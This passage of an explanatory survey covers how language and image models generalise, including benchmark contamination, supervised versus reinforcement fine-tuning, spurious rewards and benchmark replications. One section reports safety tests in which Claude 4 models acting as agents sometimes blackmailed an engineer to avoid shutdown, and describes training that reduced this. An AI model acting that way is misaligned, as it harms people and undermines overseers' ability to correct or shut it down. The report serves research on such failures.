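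The same experiment also had a version with exact copies instead of semantic duplicates. In that version, Qwen3-8B scored 99.2% on the copied mysteries and 65.6% on the other half, a gap of almost 34 points. With semantic duplicates, it scored 73.6% and 68.9%, a gap of less than five points. The two versions' scores on the other half were statistically indistinguishable. A tester would therefore have noticed the exact copies from the large gap, but the semantic duplicates raised the score on new problems about as much without producing one.

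### Whether broad training makes this good enough

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a fundamental objection to their own project. Developers may no longer need models that generalise far beyond their training data, because they can instead add every common kind of task to that data. Shallow generalisation may then be all that users need. They accept this point, but reply that developers should then say openly that test problems resemble training problems, and that interpolating between familiar examples may still not be equivalent to handling unfamiliar ones.

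Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, similarly regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, that developers prepare models for the kinds of task in well-known benchmarks. They worry that this makes comparisons between models unfair, because some models have been trained more on such tasks than others.

Researchers compared 56 pretrained models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks.

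Another of their experiments suggests that the lead on MMLU came from practice with the format, not from leaked questions. ARC and HellaSwag also have four possible answers per question. Usually, the model never sees these answers as a list, and the one it gives the highest probability counts as its choice. The newer models had no clear lead under this scoring. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models were well ahead on the same questions.

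Giving models equal practice on a task, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend, makes comparisons between them fairer, but it does not show how far any of them generalises beyond that task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that practice also changes what a test measures. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may need real reasoning to solve a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve the next. On this view, a fresh sample tests reasoning less as the training sample grows, even if every test problem is new.

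This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it depends on the definition of reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which the solver uses the steps so far to choose the next one and to decide when to stop. A well-practised method may involve no search and still be completely general. Someone who has mastered long multiplication, for example, follows a fixed routine that works for every pair of numbers. The 10,001st problem may therefore be a poor test of search but still a good test of whether the model has a method that works.

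More training can also produce a more general method, as it did in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues once there were enough different training tasks. The argument depends on how varied the 10,000 problems are and is strongest when they share a few templates.

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for models that learn from experience, is designed with this concern in mind. It groups its tasks in sets of five for training and five for testing. Each training task involves a few rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. The designers explain that if the training tasks demonstrated the whole test procedure, an improvement might only reflect the reuse of templates. If the training and test tasks had nothing in common, a failure to improve would not show that the model was unable to learn.

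### Chain-of-thought on untrained combinations

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as *chain-of-thought* reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that writes correct steps must have a general procedure, using small models trained from scratch on an artificial task.

The task uses two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the final one.

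The model was right 100% of the time on new strings when the combination of operations had appeared in its training. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The model had practised this operation as both a first and a second step, but it solved only 0.01% of the problems. Its intermediate steps were all correct, but nearly all of its final answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that it followed the most similar combination it knew.

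A model that had trained on only one order of the two operations was asked for the reverse order. It still carried them out in the order it had learned, so every intermediate step was wrong. Every final answer was right, because the two operations give the same final string in either order.

The models also failed when the strings were one letter shorter or longer than in training, often adding or dropping letters to get back to the training length. The fine-tuned Knights and Knaves models did much better on new puzzle sizes. When Zhao and colleagues added a share of about 0.015% of examples of a missing combination to the training data, the model quickly learned it. They take this as a sign that models need to see similar patterns in training. But so few examples could hardly have taught the operations from scratch, so the model must already have learned most of what it needed.

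Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. They support this with a theorem about a model's expected error on a test process that differs from the training process:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training problems, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. Δ is the distance between the two processes, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they share no problems.

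The theorem gives much less support than it seems to. It puts an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that a model will fail when Δ is large. For example, the hand-built BERT makes no errors on SimpleLogic problems, whatever distribution they come from. If the test uses only a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so it doesn't constrain the error. The last term is also valid only for a model chosen before the training data was drawn, which is why the bound fails for the image networks that fitted random labels.

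In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke discusses an earlier version of the study and objects that its conclusion is far too broad. He argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to stand in for modern ones. He also points out that the task involves no choices. Modern reasoning models often try one approach, notice a problem and switch to another, whereas shifting letters only requires carrying out instructions. Finally, he objects that the study never compares models with people, who also do worse outside their own fields.

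The revised version partly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to three billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same kind of data. They report similar trends in all of them. The other two objections stand, but the lack of a human comparison matters only for the claim about what counts as real reasoning, because a person who failed in the same way would also lack a general procedure for the task.

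The small number of combinations also limits what the experiments show. With only three in training, a model can score perfectly by treating each as a separate task, so training does little to teach it that any two operations can follow each other. The experiments show that a model can produce correct steps on a fresh sample without being able to recombine them, but models trained on thousands of varied combinations may not have this weakness.

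### A case from safety training

The same problem arises when developers train a model to behave well rather than to solve puzzles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models acted as agents, using software tools on their own, and sometimes did serious harm to achieve a goal. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been ordinary chat without tools. The researchers conclude that this training was enough for chat but did not carry over to work as an agent.

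Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of new scenarios much like those in the tests. Examples in which the model behaved well lowered the rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate automated audit that covered other situations, which the test results alone would not have revealed.

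Another set of examples worked better, though it looked less like the tests. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the model gave a careful answer without using tools. With about 3 million tokens of this material, the model did as well on the tests as with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and better in the audit. Chat-based training can therefore carry over to agents, and Kutasov and colleagues think it did so here because the answers taught the reasons for good behaviour. The rate of harmful behaviour was about 1% when they had the model rewrite its draft answers to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, and 19% when they did not.

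## Comparisons of supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Most of the fine-tuned language models described so far learned by imitating given answers, but the broadest gains came from ArgGYM, where the model learned from rewards. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tend to memorise their training data, while those trained with reinforcement learning (RL) learn rules that carry over to new variants of a task. Several later studies dispute this.

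### How the two methods differ

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce −log P(y | x), where x is a question and y is its reference answer. Every word of the reference answer becomes more likely, whether or not it matters to the reasoning.

In GRPO, a widely used version of reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes a group of answers to each question. A program scores them, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

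advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

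There are reasons to expect reinforcement fine-tuning to generalise better. The reward doesn't depend on wording, so the model can use any method that works. The model also trains on text it was already likely to write. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models trained with RL stay closer to the original model and forget less. But RL also gives full reward to shortcuts that lead to the right answer, and it can't reinforce a sound method that the model never tries.

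### A card game and a navigation task

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts both text and images. In their card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand includes at least one of them. The prompt states the rule each time.

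With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, one way to make 24 is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 if the king counts as 10. If the king counts as 13, the same formula gives 33, and a correct answer is (13 − 6 + 1) × 3. A model that can search for combinations should solve both versions, so changing the king's value is a changed-process test.

In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through New York. It learns to turn by naming compass directions, such as "northeast", but the test requires relative directions, such as "slightly left".

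All the models began with some supervised fine-tuning. Without it, RL failed, because the original model rambled instead of answering in the required format. The researchers then continued with one method or the other, using equal amounts of computation. These are the results under the new rules, as the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation:

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
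|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The losses from supervised fine-tuning are more striking than the gains from RL, which added only about three points in the card game. The study therefore supports the claim that RL teaches a general procedure less strongly than the claim that imitating answers under one fixed rule can ruin a model's performance under another.

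The two methods also used different training data. The RL models could try again after feedback from the checking program, while the supervised models mostly saw single correct answers. RL's gain under the new card rule rose from 0.48 points with one attempt to 5.99 with ten. But the difference in data doesn't explain the supervised models' losses, because their accuracy still fell when Chu and colleagues added mistakes and feedback to the supervised data.

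Chu and colleagues plot the scores under the original rules as curves, without exact figures. They report one clear failure of supervised fine-tuning under these rules, in the card game with images, where none of their extra runs scored above about 30%. However, the original-rule tests did not use proper fresh samples. The navigation routes came from the same database of 1,000 routes as the training data. The card hands were new deals, but when all the face cards count as 10, there are only 715 possible sets of four values. The card dataset has 800,000 demonstrations, according to Lin and colleagues, so most test hands would repeat numbers from training.

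The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises goes beyond the evidence. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a low score under a new rule doesn't show that a model is copying. The model could also be solving the new hand of cards correctly under the old rule.

They also changed the appearance of the tasks while keeping the rules. After training on black cards, RL raised accuracy on red ones from 23.6% to 41.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. For navigation, they used routes in cities around the world. RL raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%. This test had only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 successes. The gain from RL is too large to be luck, but the loss from supervised fine-tuning could be, since it is only one route.

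### Models that ignored the new rule

Lin and colleagues directly tested what the failing models were doing, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained models on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use other symbols, such as the numbers 1 to 4. As in the original study, accuracy under the new instructions usually fell to near zero.

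The models then received the new instructions, but their answers were scored under the old ones. In this "fake environment", success closely followed the score on the original task in Sokoban, and in the card game for one of the two models. In these cases, the models could still solve the puzzles but ignored the changed instruction.

This makes sense, because if every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can ignore that sentence and still answer correctly. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the instructions during training, replacing the Sokoban commands with random words and giving the face cards different values. Accuracy on unseen instructions rose greatly, accuracy on the original task stayed high, and success in the fake environments fell sharply.

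Varied training also makes the test easier, though. For a model that has practised with face cards worth 7, 8 and 9, a rule that they count as 5 is a new instance of a familiar kind of instruction. The same problem arose in the SimpleLogic experiments when training included the second generator. The result still shows that the fixed prompts caused the failure and that imitation doesn't make it unavoidable. It doesn't explain why RL did better in the original study, where its prompts were just as fixed.

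Lin and colleagues also tested harder problems, such as five-card hands and 10 by 10 Sokoban grids instead of 6 by 6. Models trained on answers alone did much worse on these. Training on worked reasoning helped considerably, and when combined with varied prompts it matched or beat RL. But the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with RL, so the experiment does not show that supervised fine-tuning could have done as well without RL.

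### Longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ask when supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning improves performance in other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and it did worse on some tests. With eight passes, its performance in several other subjects fell and then rose above its starting level, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the method does not generalise.

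With the number of training updates fixed, a model trained for eight passes through an eighth of the data scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, compared with 46.8% after one pass through the full set. This agrees with Kopiczko and colleagues' results on repeated training.

The data mattered at least as much:

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
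|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| NuminaMath, lower-quality solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Countdown is an arithmetic game like the card game above and has nothing to do with science or programming. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. The effect depended on the model. For InternLM2.5-20B, training on Countdown raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

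These results address a different question from the one Chu and colleagues studied. A science exam given after mathematics training also requires different knowledge, so it is not a changed-process test. Good results on such an exam are evidence of broad transfer, but a model could do badly and still have learned mathematics.

### Equal budgets

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that earlier comparisons gave RL more data. In their experiments, RL generates eight answers to each problem, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on twelve tests of general reasoning. RL raised the average score on the general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning with one answer per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the general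 tests.

They then increased the supervised data. With about 39,000 examples, which matched the number of correct answers in the RL run, the general score came close to that of RL. With about 138,000 examples, which matched the total number of answers in the RL run and included about 98,000 wrong ones, the two methods were comparable. A mixture of that same size, with 90% of the answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, did better than RL.

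Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in the training answers and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often on the general tests.

Some of the differences may simply come from how the models format their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, while the one trained on single Qwen3-14B answers scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about ten times as high, so the second model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. The average therefore measures answer format as well as reasoning.

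The best data again came mostly from a model that had already gone through RL. Together, the three challenges make a good case that imitation does not prevent generalisation, but a weaker one that RL is unnecessary. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still accepts the original claim for models that handle images, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still lists limited generalisation among the weaknesses of standard supervised fine-tuning.

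### Knights and Knaves with both methods

*Logic-RL* comes closest to comparing the two methods on a fresh sample. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers had the original model answer each Knights and Knaves puzzle many times, then trained it on the shortest correct answer to each. Both methods therefore trained the model on its own answers, which removes one difference between them.

The comparison plots accuracy on test puzzles against the memorisation score, which rises when a model solves training puzzles but fails altered versions of them. Supervised fine-tuning improved test accuracy slightly, while the memorisation score rose quickly. Reinforcement fine-tuning reached higher test accuracy with little or no increase in the memorisation score, and sometimes a decrease.

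This is better evidence for the slogan than the card game is, because it includes unseen puzzles as well as altered training puzzles. But the supervised model learned from only one short answer per puzzle, and the results of Hou and colleagues suggest that more answers might have narrowed the gap. Choosing the shortest answers may also have removed useful reasoning.

### Gains from random rewards

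Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that RL can improve some models even when the rewards don't depend on whether their answers are right. This casts doubt on whether RL teaches those models to reason, since that should require rewards tied to correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

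| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must have improved by using something it had already learned. The same rewards did little to improve Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

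Random rewards had a consistent effect, which is surprising because positive and negative advantages should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to *clipping*, a limit that GRPO puts on each update. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. A positive advantage stops pushing r up once r is above 1 + ε, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once r is below 1 − ε. Outside these limits, advantages can only push r back towards its starting value of 1.

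With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and clipping's downward push above the upper limit roughly balances its upward push below the lower one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that started at 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping never pushes it down. Clipping still pushes it up when it falls below its lower limit of 68%. Over many updates, likely tokens therefore tend to become even likelier, and the model produces its usual outputs more often.

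Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Merely making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, although some runs improved by chance.

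The use of code explains only part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, MATH-500 scores rose as much as before. They suggest that training also reduces other unhelpful behaviours, such as repetition. The first version of their paper did not identify the exact mechanism, while the February 2026 revision puts more weight on clipping and presents the use of code as a case study.

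### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues propose a different explanation, that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 and random rewards helped it recall the answers. To check for memorisation, they gave models the beginning of each problem and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem word for word with "2^24 a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7.

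Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On 100 problems from a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the model's release, it completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly. With no exact completions in 100 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the true rate for such problems is below about 3%.

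This is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in the model's training data. It doesn't show that the random-reward gain came from recalling answers, because a model may have memorised a problem's text and still solve it by reasoning. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on common benchmark problems when the numbers were changed. Memorised answers can't explain this, though memorised templates could. A more direct test would compare the gain on problems whose text the model can complete with the gain on the rest.

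Some of the gain may only reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat format, which marks the user's message and the model's reply, considerably lowered the original Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that RL should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without training.

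### Generated arithmetic as a clean test

To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a generator that builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step problems. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, and rewarding worse answers made performance collapse.

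Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation rather than strong mathematical ability explains the gains on MATH-500. This follows only if arithmetic resembles MATH-500 in every relevant way except memorisation, but it differs in several other ways.

One difference between the two tests is the model's confidence. The researchers found that the model typically gave tokens in 10-step arithmetic a probability of about 50%, while its answers on MATH-500 had high probabilities. Clipping favours only tokens that are already likely, so random rewards should do little for arithmetic whether or not the model has memorised MATH-500. The model's high confidence on MATH-500 could come from memory or from skill.

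The problems also give the model less opportunity to improve by changing strategy. A MATH-500 problem can have several approaches, and the model may get better results by choosing one of them more often. A long decimal calculation mainly requires accurate arithmetic, and writing Python is little help to a model that can't run it.

The scoring differs too. Exact answers were so rare that Wu and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a continuous one:

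reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One of their examples has the answer 8586.000365. Nearly all of it comes from 45² + 81², so a model that ignored the rest of the expression and answered 8586 would earn 0.9998. An answer of 8580 would still earn about 0.5. The results are average rewards on this scale, so they are not directly comparable with the share of MATH-500 problems solved.

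RandomCalculation is therefore a good test of whether correct rewards improve arithmetic on a fresh sample, but a poor substitute for an unseen MATH-500. New competition problems would be a closer match. Shao and colleagues tested their models on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On AIME 2024, which the model could have seen, random rewards added 10.2 points. This pattern fits memorisation, but each competition has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is less than one and a half problems.

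### Later replies

The dispute remains unsettled. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) agrees with Wu and colleagues, proposing that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. On the other side, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen's training data. This rules out one kind of overlap, but the paper acknowledges that researchers have found contamination in test sets such as MATH-500, where it would inflate scores. The conference version, *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, reports that clipping makes models more confident but that confidence alone is not enough to improve them.

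*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, gives three competing explanations: clipping that favours the model's existing behaviour, contamination, and the general strength of the model. It cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to act as a training signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. Because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, the review leaves the question open.

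An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes it harder to attribute every such gain to memorised benchmarks. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained a string of random tokens instead of a problem. When an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning came before the string, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was sharply different without the instruction. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts contained no problem to solve or recall, so the training probably strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical instructions.

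Fine-tuning can raise a model's score even on a fresh sample without teaching it a new method. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new training method on several model families and comparing it with training on random and format-only rewards. If models trained with correct rewards score much higher on new problems, as they did on RandomCalculation, the difference is more likely to come from what they learned from those rewards.

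## Observations of released models on newly made versions of public benchmarks

RandomCalculation can supply new problems at any time, but GSM8K and most other public benchmarks have no generator. Anyone who wants fresh questions has to imitate what the benchmark's makers did. If a model scores lower on the new questions, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

### New photographs for ImageNet

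In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested image recognition models from about a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

Write T for the old test set, which came from a process D, and T′ for the new one, which came from the imitation D′. With L for a model's error rate, the rise in error has three parts:

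L_T′ − L_T = (L_D − L_T) + (L_D′ − L_D) + (L_T′ − L_D′).

The drop in accuracy from the old test to the new one has three parts. The first is how much the old test overstates the model's accuracy, for example because researchers tuned models on it for years. The second is the difference in difficulty between the images produced by the two collection processes, and the third is chance in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, chance shifts accuracy by about one percentage point either way, so it can't explain the drop on ImageNet.

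One model's results aren't enough to tell how much of its fall in accuracy came from tuning on the old test set and how much from differences between the old and new test sets, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. If tuning had caused the fall, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after more years of tuning. Instead, the best models tended to lose slightly less, and the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so a model that had scored 80% fell to about 69%, and one that had scored 70% fell to about 57%.

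This makes memorisation of the test set an unlikely explanation, although Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. They suspected the way they had chosen the images. For both the old and the new ImageNet, paid annotators looked at grids of photographs and selected those that showed a given object, such as a throne. The share of annotators who select a photograph indicates how clearly it shows the object. The researchers made three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using different rules for this share:

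| Rule for choosing new images | Average share of annotators | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares in the old test set | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| The highest shares available | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but accuracy differs by 14 points between them. The main result comes from the matched set, which was designed to be as hard as the original.

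The new ImageNet test set was probably harder than the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in how the new images were matched to the old ones. They were matched on the share of annotators who said an image fit its label, but each share came from only about ten annotators, so it was a noisy estimate. The old images had already passed a quality filter and the new candidates had not, so a candidate with a high share was more likely to have got it by luck. The paper compares this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that landed heads every time, the two piles look identical, but they will differ on the next ten flips.

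Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. On average, 85.2% of them said an old image matched its label, compared with 80.7% for a new image. After correcting for this difference, only about 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the apparent failure to generalise came from a slight mismatch between the original test set and its careful replication.

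### New school problems for GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the same idea to language models. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote them without help from a language model, after seeing three GSM8K problems of the required difficulty. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The researchers then selected 1,205 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

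GSM1k was checked in several ways to see whether its problems matched those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new ones were if anything slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, though this is a weak check because such models solve few problems of either kind.

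Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 70% of both sets, chance could produce a difference of up to about 3.6 points, so it may explain many of the small drops but not the largest. These tests date from April to July 2024, and developers have since replaced the models.

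A model could score lower on the new problems and still generalise. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy did not drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. They lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if its training data included the test questions.

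To see whether memorisation caused the drops, they measured how probable each model found the text of the old test questions:

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the xᵢ are a question's tokens and c is its length in characters. A model that has trained on a text usually finds it more probable, and the models with larger drops did tend to give the old questions higher probabilities. The abstract puts the squared rank correlation (r²) at 0.36, but the analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, with a p-value of 0.03. The lower reading is more plausible, because another measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau, is only 0.29. If so, r² is about 0.13, which is a weak link.

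The exceptions also suggest that leaked questions are only part of the explanation. Llemma, a family of open mathematics models, assigned high probability to the old questions and had a few of them in its training data, but its accuracy hardly dropped on the new ones. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the old questions relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training may have exposed it to the reasoning that GSM8K needs without exposing it to the questions. Developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, including what Spiesberger and colleagues call semantic duplicates, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

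Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k secret at first but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if several open models reached 95%. The dataset is now public as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, so a high score on it no longer shows that a model can solve problems it hasn't seen.

### One hundred questions with new names and numbers

Writing new problems by hand takes a lot of work, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and had a program fill in new names and numbers, 50 times for each. Of the 25 models they tested on these 5,000 variants, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range of scores on the variants.

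The table shows some of the results, again for models from 2024 or earlier. The last two columns are for versions with one or two extra conditions, such as a phone call's price per minute dropping again after 25 minutes.

| Model | 100 original questions | Variants | One more condition | Two more conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
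| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Accuracy fell most when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With remarks of this kind, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% to 18%, and even o1-preview's fell to 77.4%.

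Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Some results in their own table count against such a general claim. GPT-4o and Llama3-8b-instruct did about as well on the variants as on the originals, and the extra conditions hardly lowered o1-preview's score.

The results with irrelevant remarks are better evidence, but for a narrower claim. School problems rarely mention a number the solver doesn't need, so a model can do well on them by finding a use for every number. This is a shortcut in the sense used earlier, and the kiwi problem is a changed-process test that exposes it. A model that wrongly uses the extra number may still work out the rest of the problem correctly, as both models did here.

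### Whether the falls were larger than chance

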